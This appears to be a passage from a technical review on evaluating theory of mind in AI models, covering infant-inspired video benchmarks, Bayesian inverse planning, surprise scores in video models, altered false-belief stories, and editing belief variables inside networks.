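### The video transformer's cues

Hein and Diepold's transformer matched the infants more closely than the earlier networks did. It usually predicted that agents would go to a preferred object, and it predicted that all agents would move efficiently. But its predicted frames show how it got some of its answers.

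The transformer's score of 92.6% on instrumental actions suggests that it had learned what the key was for. In its predicted frames, however, the key usually disappeared on the first step, before the agent had collected it, and the barrier often disappeared towards the end although nobody had used the key. Both errors come from the training videos, in which the key was always next to the agent at the start and the barrier had always gone by the time the agent reached its goal. The transformer had apparently learned the timing of these events rather than their causes.

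The transformer's score of 29.5% on inefficient agents is also closer to the infants' behaviour than the intended answer is. The infants may have expected even an inefficient agent to act efficiently in new surroundings. Hein and Diepold found that the transformer treated efficient and inefficient agents almost identically, and suggest that its error was slightly higher for inefficient agents because its training data contained none. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence of a shared expectation about rational action.

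Neither AGENT nor the Baby Intuitions Benchmark tests beliefs. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) added a matched pair of belief tasks. In both, a second agent moves the first agent's favourite object to another room. The first agent sees the move in the true-belief task but is away in the false-belief task. Another transformer, trained to predict the next frame, scored 97.5% on true beliefs and 2.4% on false ones. In nearly every case it gave the lower surprise score to the video in which the agent went to the object's real location, so the true-belief task alone would not have revealed its failure on false beliefs.

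### The hierarchical Bayesian solution

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues solved most of the benchmark by giving each agent two lasting characteristics, its preferences among objects and its efficiency. In each video the agent draws a goal according to its preferences and then plans a path to it. The agent chooses actions by the same formula as in ordinary inverse planning, with β as its efficiency. The model is hierarchical because the goal it infers in one video changes its estimate of the agent's preferences, and therefore its predictions for the next video.

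Before the first video, the model treats all possible preferences as equally likely. If it can tell which object the agent chose each time, its prediction for the next video is

P(agent chooses object i) = (1 + times it chose i) / (number of objects + number of videos).

With two objects, the probability of the favourite is 2/3 after one consistent choice and 9/10 after eight. The estimate of efficiency also changes with evidence. Its prior covers five values of β from 0.2 to 0.8 and weakly favours efficient agents, but several clumsy walks will lower the estimate.

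The model computes three surprise scores for a test video:

- The first is the largest change in the probabilities of the agent's goals since the start of the video.
- The second is the largest change in the probabilities of the five efficiency values.
- The third is the largest value of log[P(first observation) / P(current observation, given the earlier ones)], which is high when no combination of goal and efficiency explains what has happened.

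For the first two, the change is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. Suppose the favourite has a probability of 0.9 and the agent's path makes its goal clear. The score is 0.1 if the agent goes to the favourite, because that probability rises to 1, and 0.9 if the agent goes to the other object.

A fitted curve converts each score into a plausibility between 0 and 1. For goals, a change of 0.50 gives a plausibility of 0.5, while a change of 0.1 gives about 0.99 and a change of 0.9 gives about 0.01. For efficiency, a score of 0.63 gives a plausibility of 0.5. The model multiplies the three plausibilities, so a single low one makes the whole video implausible.

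Separate scores let a developer test the variables more directly than pairwise accuracy does. If an agent switches objects but walks efficiently, the goal probabilities should change sharply while the efficiency estimate stays about the same. If only one object is present and the agent makes a detour, the efficiency estimate should change but the goal probabilities should not. For these reasons, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected no single score to be enough, though they left removing scores one at a time for later work.

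The formula also gives a way to test how a learned model accumulates evidence, because the size of the model's surprise should grow with the number of consistent choices it has seen. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure this growth. Hein and Diepold's transformer was about as accurate on preferences after one familiarisation video as after eight, which isn't a fault in itself, because a probability of 2/3 is already enough to rank the two test videos correctly.

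### What the researchers built in

The Bayesian model scored 99.7% on preferences, compared with 26% to 48% for the first three networks, but it didn't have to learn most of what the task requires. It read the identity and position of every agent and object from data files, and its authors wrote the rules for movement, keys, locks and barriers. A search program supplied the most efficient path to each goal. A variant that first converted 3D scenes into the same kind of description did about as well.

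Some of the model's assumptions come close to stating the answers. The model gives every agent its own preferences, so it has no reason to predict a newcomer's choice from a familiar agent's choices, which is what the multi-agent task tests. It also counts only objects the agent can reach as possible goals, which the inaccessible-goal task tests.

The researchers fitted the curves for the first two scores on 220 synthetic episodes that included implausible behaviour, which the benchmark's training set lacks. They set the third curve by hand.

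The result therefore provides little evidence about whether a program can learn these concepts from video. It does show that a short list of assumptions about agents is enough to produce the benchmark's intended answers, and developers can compare the calculated goal and efficiency probabilities with those of a learned model. Li, Yasuda and colleagues point out that models of this kind do well on artificial benchmarks built on similar assumptions, but may do worse in real scenes that those assumptions don't cover.

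### Vision-language models

Large models that accept both video and text can answer a question about the next event directly, without a surprise score. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) tests eight of them on a version of Woodward's task. In half of the 200 videos, a person or animal walks to one of two objects. In the other half, a pendulum pushes an inanimate item, such as a ball, towards one of them. The two objects then swap places, and the model chooses between two pictures of what happens next. The person or animal should go to the same object in its new position, while the inanimate item should move in the same direction as before.

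The table gives results for the newer model from each of four companies and for 200 adults who each saw one video. The last column shows how much more often the models and the adults picked the picture with the same object when the actor was animate than when it was inanimate. For the adults, the difference is 56 percentage points (75% minus 19%).

| | Animate actor (% correct) | Inanimate actor (% correct) | Difference (percentage points) |
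|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75 | 81 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 31 |

Either column of correct answers is misleading on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the adults with inanimate objects, but mostly because it tended to predict the same direction for everything. GPT-5.2 had the opposite tendency and often predicted that a ball would follow its object. Qwen 3.5 Plus distinguished the two cases more sharply than people did.

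These models date from around the start of 2026, and the newer version in each family generally did better than the older one, so later models may well score higher. As with the Sally and Anne story, the models may also recall the published result of Woodward's experiment. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) raises the same concern because it uses another established test, in which the model has to attribute intentions to animated triangles based on their movements.

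### Where in the video the surprise arises

A model may give the surprising video a higher surprise score because of the wrong part of the video. Researchers have examined this problem most closely in physics, where the surprising video shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen.

Many of these studies use V-JEPA, a family of video models. V-JEPA turns frames into lists of numbers and predicts the lists for later frames (*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, 2025). Its surprise score is the distance between the predicted and actual lists. The lists also contain a lot of information unrelated to physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the lists from a V-JEPA 2 model. The classifiers identified which of four visual styles a video had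 with about 98% accuracy, but told possible from impossible events only about 58% of the time. Appearance could therefore easily affect a score computed from the lists, although these accuracies don't measure how much of each kind of information the model holds, because the two tasks aren't equally hard.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plotted the surprise scores frame by frame and found that the curves for possible and impossible videos were very similar. When two curves are nearly the same, a little noise can determine which has the higher average.

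Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured surprise at the time and place of the violation. For each pair of possible and impossible videos, they marked the first frame in which the relevant object's state differs and the regions where its outlines differ after that. They then compared the two videos' prediction errors, once over the whole picture and once only in the marked regions. They tested a V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by young children, using 150 pairs.

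| | Correct in the marked regions | Wrong in the marked regions |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct over the whole picture** | 47 | 19 |
| **Wrong over the whole picture** | 24 | 60 |

The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7%). Of the 66 pairs that the model got right over the whole picture, 19 had a higher error in the possible video where the violation occurred.

This model was at an early stage of training and did no better than chance by either measure, scoring 44% over the whole picture and 47% in the marked regions. Some disagreement is expected when both scores are mostly noise, and it had fallen to about 11% by the end of training. A V-JEPA model trained on a similar set of children's recordings is a more worrying case. On videos about whether objects move continuously, it scored about 80% over the whole picture but only 54% in the marked regions. Another V-JEPA model scored higher in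 the marked regions on the same videos, at about 73% compared with about 68% over the whole picture.

### Local surprise for an action

The same check would be harder to apply to an agent's behaviour, because nothing in the marked region itself makes the action surprising. Walking into a café is odd only if the person wants bread, whereas an object vanishing is impossible whatever happened earlier.

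The developer first has to decide when the action becomes surprising. The two paths may differ by a slight swerve long before either reveals the walker's goal. An inverse-planning calculation can identify when the probability of the expected goal starts to fall, and the developer can use that moment. The marked region then has to include both where the walker went and where the walker was expected to go, because the evidence may be a turn the walker didn't make.

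The developer also has to show the same two test videos after different familiarisation videos. Let s(bread, café) be the surprise in the marked region when a walker who has always bought bread goes to the café. The effect of the walker's history is

[s(bread, café) − s(bread, bakery)] − [s(coffee, café) − s(coffee, bakery)].

Suppose walks to the café are easier to predict, and the model scores them 3 and walks to the bakery 5, whatever the walker bought before. The effect is then (3 − 5) − (3 − 5) = 0, because everything that depends only on the test video cancels out. If the model adds 4 whenever a walk conflicts with the walker's history, the effect is (7 − 5) − (3 − 9) = 8. The shops still need to swap sides after familiarisation, or a model that had learned only the walker's usual direction would show the same effect.

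### Controls

Impossible events often involve unusual motion, such as an object that jumps from one place to another, and a model may react to the motion alone. To test for this, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, mirrored videos, turned them upside down and played them backwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of the motion, but only mirroring always keeps the physics plausible. On one set of videos, V-JEPA's surprise rose, as it should, for the upside-down and reversed versions but not for the mirrored ones. On another set, it rose only for the mirrored versions.

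Mirroring is useful in tests with agents too. Mirroring an entire episode should leave the order of the surprise scores unchanged. In the example of the square, mirroring only the test videos puts the bakery back on the left, where it was during familiarisation. A model that has learned the walker's preference will still get the pair right, while a model that has learned "goes left" will change from wrong to right.

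Playing a walk backwards keeps its path and speed but removes the approach to a goal. Unlike a ball falling upwards, the reversed walk may look normal, since people leave shops as well as enter them. The developer therefore has to ask people which version is more surprising rather than assume it is the reversed one.

The two test videos should also contain similar amounts of movement. An agent that makes a needless detour usually moves for longer, which gives a model more frames to make errors in. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark therefore includes pairs in which the efficient and inefficient walks take equally long. The three original networks scored at least 99% on those pairs, so the duration of the walk doesn't explain their success with efficient agents.

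People should rate every pair in the test, because a program that generates videos in bulk can produce some whose intended answer is wrong or unclear. In AGENT, 300 people gave eight ratings each, which provided ten ratings per trial for a quarter of the 960 test trials. Covering all the trials at that rate would take 9,600 ratings and about 1,200 people. The developer can also use the ratings to find pairs whose answer is debatable. In Treger and Ullman's test, a quarter of the adults chose the picture that counted as wrong for a person or animal. For pairs like these, the developer can compare the difference between the model's two surprise scores with how strongly people agreed.

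## Questions about beliefs and next actions in new and altered scenes

A high surprise score shows that a model didn't predict that a walker would enter the café, but not what the model inferred about the walker's beliefs. If the model can answer questions, the developer can ask what the walker wants, believes about the café, and will do next. But a model can answer such questions correctly by using a shortcut, so the developer needs altered copies of the scene in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

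### Questions about unseen video

In EgoToM, Li and colleagues include questions about a camera wearer's goal, present belief and next actions, and stop the video before the actions that supply the right answers. In one clip, the last frame fits several goals, but the earlier footage suggests the wearer is collecting and organising bundles of wheat.

| | Questions | Guessing | Best models | People |
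|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 351 | 33% | Over 80% | Nearly 90% |
| Belief | 334 | 25% | Just over 50% | 70% |
| Next actions | 354 | 25% | Just over 50% | 77% |

Questions about goals were easier partly because GPT-4 Turbo could invent the wrong goals fairly freely, whereas the wrong beliefs and actions it wrote had to fit the wearer's true goal. A model could therefore rule out some wrong goals from the general activity, but the belief and action questions depended on details of the final moments.

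The researchers also removed questions that a model could answer without the video. They gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 only the question and the options, in three different orders, and dropped any question that either model got right all three times. The remaining questions better test whether a model uses the video. But this filter also removes many questions that these two models could guess correctly from how people usually behave, and the researchers didn't remove questions that people could guess the same way, so the gap between people and these two models may look larger than it is.

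All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones.

MMToM-QA, a set of questions about someone in a simulated home, shows that beliefs aren't always harder than goals. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reproduce scores on a text-only version. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 95% on beliefs and 59% on goals. GPT-4o scored 75% and 40%. MuMA-ToM adds a second person to such scenes, and so also has questions about what one person believes about the other's goal. (Both are among the question sets that Zhang and colleagues used to test AutoToM.)

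### Predicting actions with explicit mental states

World models are programs that predict how a scene will change, and most represent only its physical state. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) adds the mental states of the people in the scene. In its opening example, someone moves a woman's mug to a cabinet while she is looking away. A program that tracks only the mug predicts that she will go to the cabinet.

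Their system, MENTIS, needs no training. It leads a language model through a series of steps:

- Describe the physical scene and what each person believes, wants and feels.
- Work out what the person in question can see, hear and know.
- For each possible action, predict how the scene and the mental states would change.
- Score each action for mental consistency, physical plausibility and social appropriateness.

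A fixed rule then picks the action with the best score. Fei and Zhao tested the system on 448 decisions, each with six possible next actions, from stories told in text, images or video. The table gives the average F1 score for eight language models and the scores for two of the newest. F1 is close to the percentage of correct answers here because the right answers are spread evenly over the six positions.

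| Method | Average | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only, without the story | 31.3 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| Direct answer | 63.3 | 69.6 | 68.0 |
| Reasoning before answering | 74.6 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| Majority of six reasoned answers | 77.9 | 83.6 | 80.7 |
| Structured description of physical and mental states | 82.6 | 87.5 | 84.9 |
| Full MENTIS | 87.9 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| MENTIS without mental states | 75.8 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
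| MENTIS without physical states | 71.4 | 78.0 | 75.2 |

People scored 98.5. Removing the mental states lowered the average by 12 points, which Fei and Zhao take as evidence that they are needed to predict human decisions. The results by type of story support this. With GPT-5.6 Sol, MENTIS scored 26 points higher than direct answers in stories about relations between people, but only 14 points higher in stories about objects and resources.

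However, the 12 points probably overstate the value of the mental states. Without them, MENTIS did worse than a majority vote over six ordinary answers, which didn't use an explicit list of mental states either, so part of the loss may come from running a system with a piece missing. The vote also isn't an equal comparison with the full system, which predicts a physical and a mental outcome for each of the six actions before scoring them.

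Because MENTIS writes out every step, a developer can replace one step's output with a human annotation and see how much the final score improves. Fei and Zhao did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 90.7 before any replacements. Replacing its predictions of how the scene and mental states would change added 3.5 points, replacing its descriptions of the current state added 2.8, and replacing its accounts of what the person could perceive and know added 1.7. The small gains are uncertain, since one point corresponds to only four or five decisions. Replacing the output of every step before scoring raised the score to 97.0.

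*SocialDreamer* (2026) extends the approach by giving every participant in a simulated social scene a separate physical and mental state. *MindWorldBench* (2026) extends it to testing programs that generate video from a picture. A program passes only if a character in its video acts on the character's own beliefs, even outdated ones.

### Changing one fact in a scene

The developer uses altered scenarios to find out which facts the model used, because a high score on unseen scenes doesn't show this. Some scenarios change a fact that matters, so the right answer must change, while others change only names, wording or irrelevant details, so it must stay the same.

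In the marble story, Anne moves Sally's marble from the basket to the box while Sally is away. This story shows why several alterations are needed. The table compares the right answers with those from three simple rules.

| Version | Where will Sally look? | Rule: first location | Rule: current location | Rule: first location if Sally left, otherwise current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Basket | Basket | Box | Basket |
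| Sally stays and watches | Box | Basket | Box | Box |
| Anne phones Sally about the move, and Sally believes her | Box | Basket | Box | Basket |
| Anne phones Sally about dinner | Basket | Basket | Box | Basket |
| The box is clear glass and faces the door | Box | Basket | Box | Basket |

A program using the last rule passes the usual comparison between someone who saw the move and someone who missed it. It fails when Sally hears about the move by phone, because she has left but knows where the marble is. The call about dinner is a control for programs that treat any phone call as a sign that Sally knows about the move.

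The question needs more careful wording when the box is glass. Sally believes the marble is in the basket until she enters the room and sees it in the box. So "Where does Sally think the marble is on her way home?" has a different answer from "Where does she go to get it after looking around the room?" If the tester asks only where Sally will look, a reader could reasonably imagine her walking straight to the basket.

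The developer should score the original and the altered copy together:

joint accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs.

Separate scores for original scenes and altered copies can hide a shortcut. A program that always names the object's first location gets every original right, but it gets every copy wrong when the change is a phone call about the move. Its average is 50%, but its joint accuracy, the share of pairs with both answers right, is 0%. In general, if a model gets a share a of the originals and a share b of the altered copies right, its joint accuracy is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. Two scores of 80% could mean a joint accuracy anywhere from 60% to 80%.

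Pairs whose answer stays the same need a separate joint score from pairs whose answer changes. A program that always names the first location would get every same-answer pair right if the original answer was that location, so combining the two kinds of pair would raise its score.

### Results on altered stories

In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman took false-belief stories that a version of GPT-3 had passed and changed them in ways that seem trivial to people. For example, he made a container transparent, or had a trusted person tell the character what was inside. The model failed the changed versions. Ullman concluded that it did not really understand the principle behind the stories.

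BigToM, also from 2023, made such changes on a larger scale. A language model wrote its stories from a template that links what a character perceives, believes, wants and does. The set is now too easy to tell good models apart. De Haan and colleagues list scores between 94% and 99% on a corrected version for 14 models and settings from 2024 and early 2025.

In 2025, Melanie Sclar and colleagues used a program to search for harder stories by separately varying who entered, who left, who told whom what, and who moved which object. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that on the stories selected as difficult, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B never. The scores show that a program can find stories on which these models fail, but because the search deliberately looked for failures, the scores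 don't measure how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

Models that reason before answering do better on many of these tests, but an average score may not show how they do it. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories similar to the one about Sally. Some of its questions are about a character who missed the move, and others are about a character who knows about it.

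| Model | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell by as much, so its average stayed the same. A test of false beliefs alone would have shown only the improvement. The model apparently became more inclined to treat every character as mistaken. If each false-belief question had been paired with a true-belief one, the highest possible joint accuracy would have fallen from 62.5% to 28.5%. The o1 model didn't show this trade-off, as its accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% with more reasoning.

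In early 2026, de Haan and colleagues tested newer models on stories of their own, in case the models had seen Ullman's during training. The models were GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without reasoning. The fourteen questions covered seven kinds of alteration. On ten of the questions, Claude earned full marks with reasoning and 70% without it. The other three models earned between 85% and 90%.

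Only GPT-5 earned any marks on the remaining four questions, and it earned half marks on the two that involved a transparent container. In the other two, an object lay on something instead of inside it, so anyone entering the room would see it. In one of these, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves it onto a suitcase. Claude described the story as a "classic false belief task" and wrongly answered that Adu would look on the chest.

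De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. A developer could test this by showing the model an image of the flower on the suitcase. If the model then answers correctly, it had trouble working out from the text what Adu could see. If it still names the chest, it probably isn't updating Adu's belief from what Adu sees.

### Broader tests and written belief records

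Other results also suggest that models have trouble judging what other people can see. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 questions based on 46 kinds of psychological task. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80% overall. Most models did very well on emotions, desires and non-literal language, but the median score on questions about what somebody else perceives was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

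The median covers models released since July 2023, including some very weak ones, and Tong and colleagues had every model answer with only a letter. It therefore shows that many models had difficulty, but not how well the best models could do. GPT-5.1 may also have had an advantage, because it wrote many of the questions and proposed their answers, and the researchers revised or discarded questions where human annotators disagreed with it.

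A model can answer a question correctly and still be wrong about what someone believes. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but wrongly record that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should think Alice still believes the ball is in the box.

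Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, tested for such errors by having models write down the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories. They compared these lists with reference lists and calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the model's statements that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference statements that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 61.6. In a separate task, the models received the reference beliefs and labelled them, for example as true or false and as private or shared. The best overall accuracy was 86%, but no model exceeded 75% on who had access to the information.

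Of nine models, Gemma 3 27B produced the second-best belief lists but had the lowest score on ordinary questions about the same stories, at 54%. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was away.

The absolute F1 scores mean less than the comparisons between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and its lists had scored only 73 against human ones in a trial with 21 stories. GPT-5 decided which statements matched. When the researchers used Llama 3.3 instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking changed little. The labelling accuracy is also partly inflated, because one of the seven labels was "neutral" in 92% of cases and a program could usually get it right without reading the story.

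The models in CogToM and OmniToM date from 2025 or earlier. Of the tests in this section, only Fei and Zhao's includes models from mid-2026.

### Naming a mental state and using it to predict

A model may identify someone's mental state correctly but fail to use it. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to describe mental states, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act on them. They give the example of models that can predict an opponent's next move in a game but don't adapt their own play.

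*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, the model is given part of a conversation and must identify a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In the other, the model is given only a written profile of all six mental states and must choose which of four continuations came next. The researchers withhold the earlier conversation so that the model can't simply pick the continuation on the same topic.

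Most of the 14 models scored at least 80% on identifying mental states, but most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose the continuation. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, with about 83%. When Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini's written reasoning to weaker models, those models' scores rose by up to 76 points. The researchers take this as evidence that the skill can be transferred, but the weaker models may have just followed the reasoning to its conclusion.

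The low scores may not mean that the models can't use mental states. A model that scores well below 25% consistently prefers wrong options. GPT-4o wrote those options, and they may match the profile more explicitly than the right one, which came from a real conversation. People also normally predict what someone will say from both the person's mental state and the conversation so far. Models improved steadily as the researchers restored the conversation, but it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from matching topics and how much from legitimate use of context.

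In the small human comparison, a professional counsellor correctly answered all 20 continuation questions sampled. With so few questions, the counsellor's true accuracy could be as low as 83% (the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval), about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Ordinary readers would probably do worse. When 22 people checked the questions, their agreement was only moderate, and the researchers kept just 54% of the continuation questions.

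A more direct test of functional theory of mind would keep the conversation and change one mental state in the profile. If a counselling client now trusts the counsellor, the model should give more weight to a continuation in which the client reveals something personal. Both versions would have the same topic, so topic matching couldn't explain the change. SimpleToM and RecToM, two other 2026 benchmarks, keep the story or conversation and also found that models identified mental states better than they predicted behaviour, so the gap doesn't depend entirely on DialToM's unusual format.

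### The dispute over brittleness

Ullman argues that anyone who understands false beliefs should see at once that a transparent container changes the answer. If a model passes the original test but fails the altered version, something other than that understanding probably produced its first answer.

De Haan and colleagues disagree, arguing that models may have the skill but apply it unreliably, so that unusual wording can lead them to wrong answers. In one of their stories, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had just put the toys in himself. Claude with reasoning did better on such stories, which also suggests that the necessary knowledge was available.

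But the question "Why?" may have worked as a hint, since people often ask it when they suspect a mistake. The developer can check this by asking "Why?" after correct answers too. If the model changes right answers as often as wrong ones, its corrected answer about Jake is little evidence of understanding. De Haan and colleagues also propose giving models many attempts and counting whether any succeeds. But with only two possible answers, a model that guesses will nearly always succeed within a few attempts, so the developer would have to judge the explanations as well.

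Adults also sometimes failed altered stories in a 2024 study by James Strachan and colleagues, so failing one doesn't prove that somebody lacks the concept of belief. Sahin and colleagues, who study the computations behind the models' answers, cite this study and consider it unsettled whether this kind of fragility separates models from people.

Models and people may fail for different reasons. An adult may overlook the word "glass" when reading quickly. Control questions like those in the marble story can help distinguish the causes. If a reader can't recall what the box was made of, the mistake may come from inattention. If a model correctly reports that the box is glass and that Sally is looking at it, but still predicts that she will search the basket, it had the relevant facts and didn't use them to update her belief.

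Interpreting the size of the drop requires results from people on the same questions. Suppose a model scores 95% on the originals and 60% on the altered copies. If people score 95% and 90%, the model's score falls by 35 points and theirs by 5, so the model has a difficulty that people mostly don't share. If people also drop to 60%, the altered story may be ambiguous or hard. De Haan and colleagues tested only models on their transparent containers and visible objects, so it isn't known how many people would say that Adu goes to the chest.

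A model can answer each version of a story in a fresh session, but people remember what they have read. Someone who sees the story with a wooden box and then with a glass one will notice the change and guess what the test is about. To collect this baseline, the developer should therefore show each participant only one version of any story and compare groups. This gives the average drop for people but not their joint accuracy, which requires both answers from the same person. To estimate joint accuracy as well, the developer could give some participants both versions, several weeks apart and mixed with other stories.

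## Editing a belief or desire inside the model

When a model gives the wrong answer about an altered story, it may have inferred the wrong belief or failed to use the right one. If the model has a separate variable for the belief, the developer can test the second possibility directly by changing that variable but not the observed behaviour, which is called an intervention. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) suggested such edits as future work for networks that infer people's intentions through labelled concepts.

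### What a correct edit would do

The prediction should move in the right direction, by the right amount, and only where the belief matters. In the earlier example with the broken coffee machine, changing "believes the café is open" to "believes it is shut" should raise the probability that a walker who wants coffee goes to the bakery from 5% to 50%. For a walker who wants bread, it should rise only from 73% to 88%. A network that raised both probabilities by the same amount would pass a test of direction, but the effect of its belief variable would not depend on what the walker wants.

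Doering and colleagues can say exactly what should happen to their simulated pedestrians, because they wrote the causal graph that generates the walks:

preferences → activity → destination ← beliefs

destination → walk

All 24 places are open, so any belief that one is closed is false. A pedestrian never chooses a place that it believes is closed. Suppose one pedestrian goes out for food on 40% of trips, and divides those trips among the four food places in the proportions 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The probabilities that its next trip is to each of these places are then 0.20, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.04. If the pedestrian believes that its favourite is closed, these probabilities become 0, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08. The total for food is still 40%, so the probabilities for the classrooms and gyms do not change.

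Once part of the walk is visible, some probability may properly move to other categories. If the pedestrian is heading north towards the favourite and the other food places are all in the south, a library in the north now fits the walk better than those places do. The favourite's probability should still drop to zero.

### Accuracy against a matched control

Doering and colleagues trained their network on 2,040 walks by 15 pedestrians with eight belief patterns. In one pattern the pedestrian believes everything is open, and in the others that three to five places are closed. Each test set has 480 walks, either by the same 15 pedestrians or by 15 new ones with independently drawn preferences. Two further patterns appear only in testing. In one the pedestrian believes that two places to study and three to exercise are closed, and in the other that three places to eat and two to socialise are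 closed.

Information from the earlier walks reaches the network's destination prediction only through its estimates of preferences and beliefs. The matched control has the same inputs and learns to estimate the same preferences and beliefs, but predicts the destination from its internal summaries of the walks instead. The table shows how often each program's first choice of destination was correct halfway through the walk.

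| Program | Same pedestrians, trained beliefs (%) | New pedestrians, trained beliefs (%) | Same pedestrians, new beliefs (%) | New pedestrians, new beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current walk only | 28.0 | 26.5 | 25.8 | 27.5 |
| Adds earlier and recent walks | 31.5 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 28.3 |
| Matched control | 31.5 | 27.5 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Network with the bottleneck | 36.3 | 36.1 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
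| Hand-written inverse planning | 34.8 | 40.4 | 34.0 | 39.8 |

The bottleneck network beat its control by 5 to 9 points in these tests, averaged over three training runs. But in a separate set of five runs, the control was right 25.3% of the time and the bottleneck network 19.6%. The bottleneck may therefore have no reliable advantage in accuracy.

Its advantage is that the developer can edit it. The control also produces belief estimates, but changing them doesn't change its predicted destination. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports the same trade-off for networks that predict, for example, the severity of arthritis from labelled concepts such as bone spurs. Learning the concepts as extra outputs, without a bottleneck, lowered the prediction error but made edits impossible.

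### Strong desire edits and weak belief edits

To edit desires, Doering and colleagues replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those typical of another activity. They used either the average estimate for pedestrians doing that activity or a hand-made set of preferences divided equally among its four places. After half the walk, the average estimate raised the probability of the new activity's places by about 0.14 to 0.15, and the hand-made preferences by 0.33 to 0.34. The probabilities shifted significantly in the right direction for nearly every combination of old and new activity.

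Even the larger shift is less than half the size it should be. A pedestrian who wants only food always goes to a food place, so the probability of the new activity should rise to 1. The five activities the pedestrian was not pursuing start with an average probability of at most 0.2, so the average rise should be at least 0.8. The hand-made preferences favor a single activity more strongly than ordinary pedestrians' preferences do, which may explain part of the shortfall.

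To edit beliefs, the researchers marked the pedestrian's actual destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. They used only walks to one of the pedestrian's three favourite places. The destination's probability should have fallen to zero, but it fell by an average of only 0.015 for the original pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. The other places in the category gained 0.006 in both groups, so more than half of the lost probability went to places outside the category.

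The direction of the effect is also less certain for the original pedestrians than the 206 edited walks suggest. When the researchers averaged the walks by pedestrian, the fall was only borderline significant for the original pedestrians (p = 0.052) but remained clear for the new ones (p = 0.0006).

### What accuracy could not reveal

Doering and colleagues also trained a version of the network without the belief variable, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the full network's on both the original and the new pedestrians. Removing the preference variable instead lowered accuracy substantially. A developer who looked only at the full network's accuracy therefore could not have told that the belief variable was weak. The good results on new belief patterns would not have revealed this either, because a network that ignores beliefs does not depend on the belief patterns it saw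 in training.

The network estimates beliefs poorly. It classifies 76% of them correctly, but always answering "open" would get 86% right, because the pedestrians believe on average that only 3.25 of the 24 places are closed. The researchers therefore also report F1 for the closed beliefs alone, which was 33% at the end of training. They compare this with 0% for always answering "open", but always answering "closed" would score 24%, so the network's advantage is much smaller than their comparison suggests.

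In a second simulation, the researchers added training patterns with six to twelve closed places. F1 rose from 39% in comparable runs to 52%, which they take as evidence that the network had seen too few examples. But the F1 score for always answering "closed" also rises, from 24% to 46%. The area under the precision-recall curve, which uses the network's full ranking of the beliefs, rose by about as much as it would for random guessing. Better belief estimates may not account for much of the improvement.

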